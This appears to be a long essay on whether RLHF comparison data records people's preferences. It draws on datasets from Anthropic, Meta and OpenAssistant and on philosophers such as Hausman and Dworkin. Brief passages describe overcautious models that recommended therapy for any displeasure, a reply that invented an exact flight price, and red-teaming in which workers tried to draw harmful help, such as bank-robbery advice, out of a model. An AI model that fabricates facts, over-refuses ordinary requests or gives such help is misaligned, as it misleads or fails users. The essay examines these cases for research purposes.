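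The detailed instructions also took priority over what an ordinary asker might like. In one example, someone asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and one reply gives an exact price, $317, for a particular date. The instructions call this a terrible response that workers should never reward, because the model had no access to prices and didn't know when the person wanted to fly. A better reply admits this and estimates a few hundred dollars. A traveler might well prefer the exact price until they learned that the model had made it up. The criterion protects people from that mistake, but a worker who applies it is reporting which reply meets Anthropic's standard.

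Workers didn't always check the answers to their own prompts thoroughly. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often chose replies with web addresses that didn't work. Writing a prompt doesn't give a person the time or motivation to check the answer, particularly if nothing depends on the answer being right.

Meta used a similar design on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 models. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how workers wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two versions of the model, using criteria that Meta provided. The researchers preferred a simple choice between two answers mainly because it let them collect more varied prompts. They collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

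The workers had to pick a winner in each comparison and mark it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Anthropic's researchers had ignored the strength of a preference once the comparison was in the training data, but Touvron and colleagues used it in training. They subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the winner scores two points above the loser, a margin of one point raises the penalty from about 0.13 to about 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart.

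Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines, since an answer with bomb-making instructions could be both helpful and unsafe. For safety, the workers concentrated on prompts designed to draw out bad answers and also labeled whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen answer was safe and the other wasn't; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The researchers excluded every pair in which a worker had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer safer answers. This may be a sensible rule for a safety dataset, but it means the researchers discarded workers' choices that contradicted their own view of what people prefer.

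### Choosing the more harmful answer

Anthropic's other task was red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The screen looked almost the same as in the helpfulness task, but workers tried to make the model help with something harmful or use abusive language, and then chose the more harmful reply.

A worker who has been told to pick the worse of two replies might ask for help robbing a bank. If one reply refuses and the other offers advice about alarms, the worker picks the advice. The judgment is first-person, but the worker isn't planning a robbery and would presumably be troubled if the model gave real robbers such advice. To teach a reward model harmlessness, the developer has to reverse the label and treat the reply the worker didn't pick as the preferred one.

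If the worker preferred the harmful reply because choosing it was the way to do the job properly, that was a preference about doing the job. The worker would have it for every pair of replies, so a developer can't learn from it which reply the worker would like a model to give. The choice fits the imaginary robber's wishes much better than the worker's own. The worker therefore resembles a stranger judging on someone else's behalf, except that the worker also invented that person.

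Workers who write their own prompts don't necessarily choose the reply they prefer. This is easy to see in red-teaming, where the criterion favors replies that most people don't want. A worker's choice can also differ from their preference when the criterion is "more helpful", but this is harder to notice because the more helpful reply is often the one they like.

Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more harmful reply because the chosen reply became part of the conversation, so picking the worse one each time could lead the model further astray and expose more of its weaknesses. But the conversations got worse as they went on, so beyond the first turn the data had few examples of good replies to harmful requests. Models learned from the comparisons what to avoid but little about what to do instead. Earlier in the project, many trained models had responded to anything remotely sensitive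 in the same exaggerated way, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had hoped for a model more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it.

They recommended that other developers have workers choose the better reply, and planned to do so themselves. But in early versions of the experiment, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behavior sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply, and the confusion often led to errors in the data. These workers had to switch from wanting the attack to succeed while writing the prompt to wanting it to fail while choosing a reply.

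### Volunteers who ranked other people's answers

Unpaid contributors don't necessarily judge their own prompts either. OpenAssistant was a public project in which more than 13,000 volunteers built a set of conversations for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project's website split each conversation into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, write a reply in the role of the assistant, write the user's next message, label messages for quality, or rank several replies to the same message. People were supposed to write the replies themselves, and moderators banned contributors who pasted in ChatGPT text.

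People wrote so many opening prompts that the site ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that the lottery had not yet selected. The guidelines told people to ask questions that reflected real-life situations and needs, but someone who needed an answer could not rely on getting one from the site.

The site let different people write the user's first and second messages, and the second could change the original intent or take the conversation in another direction. If Ruth had submitted her prompt, another volunteer could have replied in her place that the speech was really for a retirement party. A long conversation of this kind has no single asker, so no one person's wishes can settle which reply is best.

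Volunteers ranked replies according to written guidelines. They had to consider which reply best satisfied the user's request, putting accuracy and helpfulness first, and were told not to rank replies by their personal beliefs. They had to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings and rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct one and above a wrong one.

The project's standard setting called for three rankings, which it merged using a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so the method settles those pairs first. It then places A above B, because two of the three did, giving A, B, C. If a later pair would contradict those already settled, the method skips it. Kilcher and colleagues wanted a consensus because individual rankings varied so much and they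 were building an assistant for general use. They describe the rankings as user preferences, but by "user" they mean a contributor to the site, not the person who asked the question.

### Collections that contain both kinds of judgment

Most developers collect either first-person or third-party judgments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which the same people judged answers to prepared prompts and to their own. Meta collected the 233,319 comparisons in two rounds in 2025 from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

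Annotators began with the prepared prompts. A Llama model wrote 1,146 of these in English, in the voice of someone asking a chatbot for help, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The prompts cover everyday uses such as travel plans, career advice and editing, and leave out politics and health. Later, the annotators wrote their own prompts. The instructions, in wording borrowed from PRISM, asked for something that was important to them or represented their values.

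The prepared prompts let the researchers see how much people differ when they judge the same answers. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators' own prompts better covered what people really ask chatbots.

Annotators were told to rely on personal opinion in both parts, so they never had to work out what another person wanted. That would have been difficult for the prepared prompts because a model wrote them, so no person was asking. Judgments on these prompts are third-party, but annotators were asked what a developer would ask the person who wrote the prompt. They probably had to imagine having the problem described or choose the text they liked best.

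Even the conversations that began with a prepared prompt became partly first-person, because each ran for two to four turns and the annotator wrote every prompt after the first. An annotator might start with a prepared request for restaurant suggestions, choose an answer, and then ask which of the restaurants suits a vegetarian. Researchers who want to separate first-person from third-party judgments therefore have to separate turns as well as conversations.

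Each first turn had four answers, one of them an ordinary short reply. The model wrote the other three together and was instructed to make them represent diverse values. The researchers had found that separately generated answers tend to express similar values, which leaves a person with different values nothing suitable to choose. First-person judgment has the same limitation, because askers can only pick from the answers they are given. If both drafts of Ruth's speech had been sentimental, her choice would have shown only which one she disliked less.

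Community Alignment shows how one group of people judges under both arrangements, but it can't show how well a stranger's verdict matches an asker's, because the two parts use different prompts. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a collection in which users and outsiders judged the same material. Crowdworkers held dialogues and then answered questions about each one, including how much they had liked it. Three other people read the same dialogues and a description of the setting, then answered the same questions as if they had been the users, and the researchers averaged their scores. The ratings apply to whole dialogues, not to pairs of answers, but each user's rating can be compared with the outsiders' average for the same dialogue.

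### Careless votes and how to detect them

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their prompt and asks them to choose one. This produces first-person judgments from real users, on a scale no paid study could match. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users often know more about the subject of their questions than a hired rater. But nobody pays them to compare the answers or checks whether they did. A user in a hurry may click either one to get on with the task.

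The usual checks on annotators don't help when people judge answers to their own prompts. Meta tested its annotators with prompts for which only one of the answers offered was relevant. A request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. This test works only if the company chooses the prompt. Another check is to ask people to repeat a judgment, but they have to agree to do so.

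Cai and Li propose to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads the answers should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while a user who clicks at random will choose it about half the time. Let μ (mu) be the share of comparisons in which people in general would prefer the stronger model's answer, and let η (eta) be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

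P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. Over fifty votes, they would pick it about 37, 31 and 25 times. Chance makes these users harder to tell apart, since a random clicker will quite often pick the stronger model 28 or 29 times.

For this reason, Cai and Li estimate attentiveness for all users together, using an expectation–maximization algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. From that guess and a user's votes, it calculates the probability of each level of attentiveness for that user. It then uses everyone's results to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. The developer keeps the votes of users who are probably attentive and discards the rest.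 The calculation uses only which model won each vote, not the text of the prompts or answers.

The method also needs a separate estimate of μ, because different combinations of μ and η can produce the same votes. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, in which case third-party judgments would help determine which users count as attentive to their own prompts.

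The researchers simulated users because they couldn't hire real ones. Each of the 400 simulated users made 50 comparisons. An existing reward model picked the answer when the user was paying attention, and otherwise the answer was chosen at random. The researchers then trained a language model on the comparisons with direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version.

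| Share of attentive choices won by the stronger model (μ) | Trained on all users | Trained on users the method ranked as most attentive | Trained on users who truly were most attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality and had no effect when they were the same, as the formula predicts. It also needs many votes from each user. Fifty votes may be realistic for a regular ChatGPT user, but the average Chatbot Arena visitor cast fewer than three.

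A more serious problem is that η measures how much a user agrees with people in general. Suppose the stronger model writes long, warm answers that most people like, and the weaker one is brief and dry. Ruth might read every word and still choose the weaker model half the time because she likes brevity. The formula would give her an η of 0, the same as someone who clicks at random. The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for every user. Cai and Li suggest relaxing this by grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which might correct Ruth's score if enough users share her taste or if it can be inferred from her prompts. In the main simulations, every attentive user's preferences came from a single reward model, so these simulations didn't test whether the filter can distinguish someone like Ruth from someone who isn't reading.

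## Whether a comparison made for someone else is a preference

The stranger liked draft A better but picked draft B when asked which of Ruth's drafts was more helpful. A developer would still store that choice as "preference data". Whether "preference" is the right word is partly a matter of usage, but the answer also determines who can correct the data. If a comparison reports what the stranger wants, nobody else can correct it. An expert can correct a judgment about how good an answer is, and Ruth can correct a guess about what she wants.

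### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's or group's own comparative evaluation. It concerns value, not fact, and it compares two things, whereas calling something good evaluates only one. Because a preference always belongs to someone, "Ruth prefers draft A" is a statement about Ruth, while "draft A is better" is a statement about the draft.

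Economists often infer a preference from what someone picks, and some treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. Others regard them as states of mind that help explain choices, partly because people have preferences between things they can't choose, such as the prizes in a lottery. On that view, the stranger can prefer one of Ruth's drafts without ever being able to receive either.

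Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four everyday meanings of "prefer" and "preference". Someone who prefers yellow roses to red ones enjoys them more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better, which Hausman calls a comparative evaluation. An employer with a hiring preference for some group gives its members a better chance, without necessarily liking them more or thinking them superior. A waiter who asks whether a customer would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which one to bring.

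A comparative evaluation can be partial, ranking things by one criterion, or total, ranking them by everything the person considers relevant. Hausman's example is Margaret Thatcher, who might oppose government health care on ideological grounds but favor strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. To decide, she has to weigh these considerations against each other. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean total evaluations when they talk about preferences, and that they should, because a total evaluation determines what a person chooses unless they make a mistake.

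What the person is comparing also matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they plan to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Most philosophers therefore say that people have preferences between states of affairs, not between objects. "The stranger prefers draft A" is incomplete in the same way. It could mean that the stranger would rather hear draft A, would rather Ruth received it, or would rather mark it as the winner. The last preference, like the red-teaming worker's preference for doing the job properly, gives no information about the answers.

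The form of the data can't settle whether a comparison made for someone else is a preference. Logicians use the same rules for "prefers" and for the impersonal "is better than", and the Bradley–Terry formula works as well on chess results, which don't record anyone's preferences, as on choices between answers.

### Four readings of one verdict

Suppose a file shows only that a stranger chose draft A, the funny speech, over draft B, the warm one. At least four different states of mind could explain that choice.

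- The stranger wants A for themselves. They enjoy dry humor, and if they had to give or sit through one of these speeches, they would pick this one. This is a personal preference.
- The stranger wants Ruth to get A. They think it's unkind to gush over an old man in public and would like her not to do it. This is an external preference, a term from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for a preference about what other people do or get.
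- The stranger judges A to be the better speech of its kind. The prompt asked for a short speech, A is half as long, and the guidelines put following the prompt first. This is a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, and a person who never wants to hear another birthday speech can make it.
- The stranger predicts that Ruth would choose A. They suspect that people who ask for a short speech are often nervous about giving it.

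The personal and the external preference are both preferences in the ordinary sense, though they are about different things. The prediction is a belief about someone else's preference. Whether the goodness-of-a-kind judgment is a preference is disputed, and this case matters most in practice because so many developers give their raters criteria to apply.

One rater can be in several of these states at once. A rater who cringes at sentimental speeches may also think people shouldn't give them, and may then find it easy to believe that Ruth doesn't want to give one.

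### The argument that raters apply a standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most of what developers call preference data consists of goodness-of-a-kind judgments. They start from the questions developers ask raters, such as how well a response follows the instructions, whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, or, in robotics, how well a robot achieved its goal. The answers describe how good something is as a response or as a piece of robot behavior in one context, not how good it is overall or for the user's life as a whole.

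From this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that raters' comparisons are "typically not their preferences as end users". If the comparisons are still called preferences, they are derivative, because the rater ranks one answer above another only because it better meets a standard. The stranger puts draft B first because it's more helpful, and would put draft A first if that were more helpful. Training on such comparisons therefore brings a model closer to the standard, by giving it examples from which it can learn roughly what helpfulness is. RLHF is usually described as a way to align models with human preferences, a description they call misconceived.

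Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't mean this as a complaint about RLHF. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. They consider people's preferences a poor target because preferences change over time, differ between contexts, and can be harmful to others. On this view, a stranger's judgment isn't an inferior substitute for Ruth's own choice, because the aim isn't to record what Ruth wants. A good assistant would still have to find out what she wants, but they treat that as a separate task from learning how to assist people in general.

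In their account, people make decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options in several respects, which for Ruth's drafts might be length, warmth and how easy each would be to read aloud. The person then weighs these evaluations against one another, as far as possible, and finally chooses. The preference comes out of the weighing. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference made their own evaluations, but the guidelines ranked correctness above clarity and so largely fixed in advance how much each evaluation counted. A rater who cares more about clarity than correctness would have ranked some pairs differently without the guidelines.

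Some instructions make the verdict depend even less on the rater's own views. Under the same guidelines, raters break ties in favor of shorter answers. A rater who follows this rule gives shorter answers an advantage, whether or not the rater likes them or thinks them better, just as an employer with a hiring preference gives some candidates an advantage in Hausman's example.

Hausman's distinction between partial and total evaluations also supplies an objection. If a preference can rank things by a single criterion, a rater who judges draft B more helpful prefers it with respect to helpfulness. Philosophers often use "preference" this way, to mean the separate reasons a person has to favor one option over another. So the label "preference data" isn't simply an error.

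A judgment by a criterion is a partial preference only if the rater gives that criterion some weight in their own choices. Someone can count the words in each draft without having any preference about length, and a rater can apply a criterion of politeness without caring whether chatbots are polite. Most raters probably do give some weight to helpfulness and truthfulness, but the comparison doesn't show how much, and without knowing that, nobody can work out which answer the rater would choose all things considered.

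### Instructions that set no standard

The argument is less secure where developers give raters no criterion. The Community Alignment annotators were told to judge answers to prepared prompts by personal opinion. They had no use for the restaurant suggestions or career advice they compared, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are still right that the annotators weren't end users. But their claim that the comparison derives from a norm may not hold, since an annotator who picked the funnier answer because it made them laugh was applying no standard.

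Other annotators given the same instruction may have already had a standard in mind. Anyone who has used a chatbot has some idea of what a good reply looks like, and can easily read "Which do you prefer?" as "Which is the better reply?" An annotator may also have had no view until asked. Psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the setting and wording of the question influence the result. An annotator who has never thought about birthday speeches would have to decide on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.

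In their HALIE framework, Lee and colleagues treat who judges as independent of what they judge, which is a reason not to assume that a third party always judges quality. They use "preference" for attitudes such as enjoyment or satisfaction, and "quality" for things such as accuracy and fluency. A first-person or third-party judge can report either. In one task, people wrote metaphors with a language model's help. Lee and colleagues list how interesting outside readers found a metaphor as a preference, and how apt the readers found it as a measure of quality. The writers reported both their satisfaction with the result and how helpful the model had been. An outside reader can also think a story is good and dislike it, and a researcher can ask about either judgment.

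This narrows what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have shown. Their argument depends on which question the rater answers, not on who wrote the prompt. Someone who judges replies to her own prompt by a company's criterion is also making a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, and a stranger who reports which joke he found funnier is expressing a preference.

Whether a response is "more helpful" depends on what the asker wants. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' analysis, a person who judges whether an act is helpful has to estimate the recipient's goals and then judge whether the act served them. The stranger who called draft B more helpful had assumed that Ruth wanted a toast and somewhere to put a family memory, which was an incorrect prediction about her. People can usually judge grammar, factual accuracy and adherence to a word limit without guessing at the asker's goals.

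### Preferences about what other people get

The case for calling a stranger's comparison a preference can rest on what the stranger wants for someone else, rather than on the stranger's own tastes or standards. Parents want things for their children, and donors for people they will never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists concern for others, views about social justice and moral commitments among the sources of people's preferences. A stranger can sincerely want Ruth to have the funny speech, and that preference would be as genuine as Ruth's own.

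In a 1976 New York Review of Books essay on university admissions, Dworkin questioned whether anyone should act on such a preference. He criticized a form of utilitarianism under which officials should choose whichever policy satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength. He argued that this theory treats everyone as an equal only if officials leave out external preferences, even though putting each person's wishes into the same calculation seems to be enough.

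One of Dworkin's examples is a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theater. In a version with invented numbers, 45 residents want to go to the theater, 40 want to swim, and 15 would do neither but favor the pool because they admire athletes. The theater wins by 45 to 40 if officials count only what people want for themselves, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if they also count the admirers. The theatergoers then lose because fewer people think well of them than of the swimmers. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. He thought it would be equally unfair if the 15 favored the pool because they considered the theater immoral.

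Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, restated the argument with the example of Sarah, whom many people in her community love so much that they want her preferences to count twice. If the government counts this wish along with all the others, Sarah gets more than her share, much as if the constitution had said that she counts double. Officials following a theory that tells them to weigh everyone equally would then be putting into effect the view that some people deserve more weight. Dworkin considered this a contradiction.

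Several philosophers and legal scholars disagreed. H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference is counted twice in such cases, and that discarding what Sarah's admirers want undercounts them. Dworkin replied that this would be a fair complaint about votes, since someone who votes for Sarah's success has no other vote and loses their say if officials discard it. But a person can have any number of preferences, and the calculation still includes everything Sarah's admirers want for themselves.

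Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions the supposed contradiction. If officials counted a Nazi's preference for his own theory of justice and it won, they would justify the result on the ground that it satisfied the most preferences, not that the Nazi's theory was true. Chang still excludes external preferences as incompatible with equal concern for everyone, and reports that the economist John Harsanyi, who had earlier wanted to count altruistic wishes, later excluded them too. Chang's main change to Dworkin's rule is to keep preferences that people have about their own lives for moral reasons. Under this rule, Ruth's wish to have no crude jokes in her speech counts even if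 she wants this because she thinks them wrong, but a stranger's wish that she have none doesn't.

None of these writers had language models in mind, and their argument only partly applies here. A file of third-party comparisons contains no choice by Ruth, so the stranger's wish for her replaces her own preference rather than adding to it. This is arguably worse for Ruth than double counting, since the theatergoers' own preferences were at least counted.

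A comparison is also more like a vote than like the preferences in Dworkin's reply to Hart, because the rater gets only one choice for each pair. A rater who uses it to express a wish for Ruth has none left to express their own. Even so, Hart's complaint doesn't seem to apply, because it assumes that the person has a claim to an equal say in the outcome, and it's hard to see what claim a stranger has to a say in a speech for Ruth's father.

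People have a stake in some answers to other people's prompts. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to explain bomb-making to their neighbor may want to protect their own safety, which is a personal preference. Dworkin likewise accepted that a government could restrict pornography if it caused violent crime, because the justification would then rest on harm rather than on what the majority thought of the people who read it.

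Dworkin also didn't object to people arguing and voting for what they consider just, even when they have nothing to gain. He objected to treating the mere fact that they hold such views as a reason to act on them. The same distinction applies to raters. If the stranger believes that elderly fathers are often embarrassed by praise, a developer can check whether that's true and use it if it is. But the stranger's wish for Ruth to give a funny speech isn't a reason to write her one.

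### Combining interests and combining judgments

In a 1977 survey of social choice theory, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between combining people's interests and combining their judgments. A group dividing a budget combines interests when it reconciles what each member wants to receive. A committee voting on which policy would be best for the public combines judgments, because each vote expresses an opinion about the same question.

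A majority can correct individual mistakes in judgments. Suppose three raters check whether an answer contains a factual error, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time, or about 84% with five such raters. The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785. If each rater is wrong more often than right, the majority is wrong even more often than a single rater, and a majority doesn't help if all the raters share the same mistaken belief.

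When people's interests differ, there's no mistake for a larger sample to correct. If seven in ten people who ask for a birthday speech want a warm one, a survey of a thousand of them will measure that share more accurately than a survey of ten. But the majority can only determine who gets their way, and it doesn't make the people who want a funny speech wrong.

What developers call comparisons affects how they should handle them. If the comparisons are judgments of quality, it makes sense to hire experts, give more weight to the better ones, and drop a verdict that two other raters contradict. The raters don't need to use the answers themselves, and it may help if they don't, since they then have nothing to gain from a particular result. If the comparisons express interests, an expert's should count no more than anyone else's, a dissenting verdict is as valid as the rest, and the people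 whose interests matter are those who will receive the answers. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT would then be an odd group to make the decision, unless someone had given them the authority to do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe what can go wrong when developers confuse preferences with judgments. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting their answers is a reasonable way to find out what would please users, but a poor way to find out whether the company should build the model, because the users weren't asked about the rights of the stories' owners. Or suppose that raters judge whether messages are harmful, and most of them don't recognize a particular antisemitic allusion. If each rater counts equally, the majority will label the message harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving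 more weight to people whom the harm would affect. One possible justification, which treats the raters' verdicts as judgments, is that those people tend to know more about the harm. Another is that their interests deserve priority. Both justify giving affected people more weight, but only the first would also justify giving more weight to a well-informed outsider.

### Three tests

The same record can have four different meanings, so a developer who wants to know which one a comparison has must ask how the rater would respond if circumstances changed.

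The first test is whether a rater who knew everything about the two answers could still be mistaken. The test assumes full knowledge because any preference can rest on a false belief, as when the traveler trusts an invented flight price. If the stranger has read both of Ruth's drafts carefully and likes A better, they have nothing further to be wrong about. A judgment of quality can still be wrong. A rater might notice every error in both answers about the Euro 2024 football tournament and still choose the one that names England as the winner, which is a mistake under the HelpSteer3 guidelines. Similarly, a rater who knows both of Ruth's drafts thoroughly can still be wrong about which one Ruth would prefer.

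The second test is whether the rater would defer to the asker's choice after learning it. A rater who was predicting Ruth's choice has to defer, since her choice shows whether the prediction was right. A rater who likes A has no reason to defer. Neither does a rater who was judging factual quality, because Spain would still have won the tournament even if the person who asked about it had picked the answer that named England. A rater who was judging helpfulness should defer in part. On learning that Ruth chose draft A, the stranger may realize that they misjudged what she needed, but they may also think that she overlooked something.

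The test separates two kinds of external preference. If the stranger wanted Ruth to have whatever she would choose, and assumed that was draft B, they will want her to have draft A once they learn she chose it. Their original verdict was a prediction of her choice, made with good will. If they wanted her to give a warm speech because they think a father deserves one, her choice of the funny draft will disappoint them but won't change what they want for her. Dworkin had most reason to worry about this second kind.

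The third test is whether new instructions could change the verdict without changing what the rater wants or what type of report the verdict is. The second condition is needed because instructions can always change what a rater clicks on. If a stranger has been reporting what they like and the developer starts asking about helpfulness, the stranger will give different answers, but those answers will be reports of something else. A judgment of quality can change and still be a judgment of quality. If the developer rewrites the guidelines so that a speech must contain a toast, the stranger will judge draft B better where they had judged draft A better, without wanting anything new. A prediction can also change, if the developer tells the stranger to predict the choice of a different asker. A report of what somebody wants can't change in this way, because it changes only when the want does.

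The table shows the test results for all four readings and for Ruth when she picks a draft she intends to use. The last column gives the benchmark, which is what a researcher would need to examine to tell whether the verdict was right.

| What the verdict expresses | Could the rater be wrong, knowing both answers well? | Would the rater give way on learning the asker's choice? | Could new instructions change the verdict but not the want? | Benchmark |
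|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater wants A for themselves | No | No | No | None |
| The rater wants the asker to get A | Not about the wish, though perhaps about whether A is good for the asker | Only if they wished the asker to have whatever the asker would choose | No | None |
| The rater judges A the better answer of its kind | Yes | No, unless the standard depends on what the asker wants | Yes | The standard |
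| The rater predicts that the asker would choose A | Yes | Yes | Yes | The asker's choice |
| The asker chooses A in order to use it | No | Doesn't arise | No | None |

Ruth's choice gives the same results as a stranger's personal preference, as one would expect if both are preferences, but hers is about the speech she will actually give. The row describes an asker who picks what she wants to use. It doesn't show how often people who judge answers to their own prompts do that. When a company tells the asker which criterion to apply, her verdict belongs in the row for judgments of quality.

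Developers seldom show a rater what the asker chose, and they rarely have that choice on record. The second test therefore needs prompts whose askers have recorded a choice. After raters have given their verdicts, a researcher could reveal what the askers picked and let the raters revise. Some would change their verdicts to please the researcher, so it would help to ask for their reasons. Developers could run the third test on almost any collection by giving the same pairs to comparable raters under two sets of guidelines and also asking each rater which answer they would want for themselves. If the verdicts changed with the guidelines but what the raters wanted for themselves did not, the verdicts would be judgments by a standard.

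### What would count as a wrong answer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the stronger argument where raters work from written criteria. A rater's comparison may match what the rater wants, and may reflect a reason the rater cares about, but the criteria explain the verdict and are the basis for judging it wrong. A developer can check the comparison by asking specialists to apply the same criteria or by looking up the facts. Low agreement with askers wouldn't show that these raters had done badly, because askers might want something the criteria leave out. That would be a reason to change the criteria.

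When the instructions ask raters to infer what the user intended, as InstructGPT's did in part, the comparison is at least partly a prediction, and it should be checked against the user's own choice. A panel of experts can't replace the user, because experts who agree may all have made the same wrong guess about what the user wanted.

Open instructions leave the most doubt. A rater's verdict on a stranger's prompt may then be a real preference, but it is the rater's own, and neither Ruth nor an expert can show that it is wrong. Researchers can ask the rater again to see whether the answer is stable, or ask many people to learn how tastes are distributed. To use the result as evidence of what Ruth wanted, they would also have to show that people like the rater tend to want the same things as people like Ruth.

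## What a verdict on one's own conversation shows

Ruth wanted the funny speech, and nobody can correct her about that. But a developer who trains on her choice usually also assumes that she would choose the same draft again tomorrow, and often that she is better off with it. Researchers can check how stable such choices are by asking people twice. To find out whether the answers helped, they have to look at what people think and do afterwards.

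### Asking the same person again

Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same verdict when asked again or in another format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured it for people judging answers to their own questions. Participants used a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to list about 100 of their recent queries, and newer models then answered some of them. The judgments were therefore first-person and the questions were real, though most participants had presumably dealt with whatever they were asking about before they judged the new answers.

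Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They stuck with 34 of the 46 answers they had first called "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). One would expect a gap in that direction, but with so few people it could be chance. The form also allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 people's changed judgments may have been ties. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, and people are probably less consistent on ordinary pairs.

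A rate of 68% is easy to misread. Suppose a person has a usual favorite in each pair and picks it with probability p each time, independently, with no ties. Two verdicts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Someone who picks their usual favorite with probability p = 0.8 will make the same choice twice with probability 0.68, so they will seem to change their mind on about a third of the pairs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can defensibly train on it. They worry more about people who have no preference at all, because those people still record an answer.

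### From no opinion to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a range by how much they reveal about what a person values. A non-attitude, at the bottom, is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers to the same political question months apart. A constructed preference reveals somewhat more, but the person forms it only when asked and may answer differently next time. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do. A fourth category, the measurement artifact, covers faults in the task, such as a confusing question or a rater who didn't read the answer.

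To tell these apart, a researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reorder the options, or check whether a person takes the same position on different items about the same value. None of these checks shows whether people understand the question differently from one another. If one person always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "comforting", both will pass every check.

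Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two datasets. Only one of them, PRISM, contains first-person ratings, which participants gave by scoring answers to their own prompts with a slider. They found 683 pairs in which the same participant had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the hundred-point scale. The median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which suggests that a few people with many repeated exchanges and consistent scores lower the overall share.

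In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

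These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. A PRISM score may also depend on what else is on the screen. Participants scored up to four opening answers together, so a plain greeting might score higher beside three similar ones than beside three livelier ones, even if the participant's taste in greetings hadn't changed. Still, a developer would be wrong to treat the difference between scores of 50 and 100 for "Hello" as a fact about someone's values, and nothing in the file distinguishes that exchange from one about religion.

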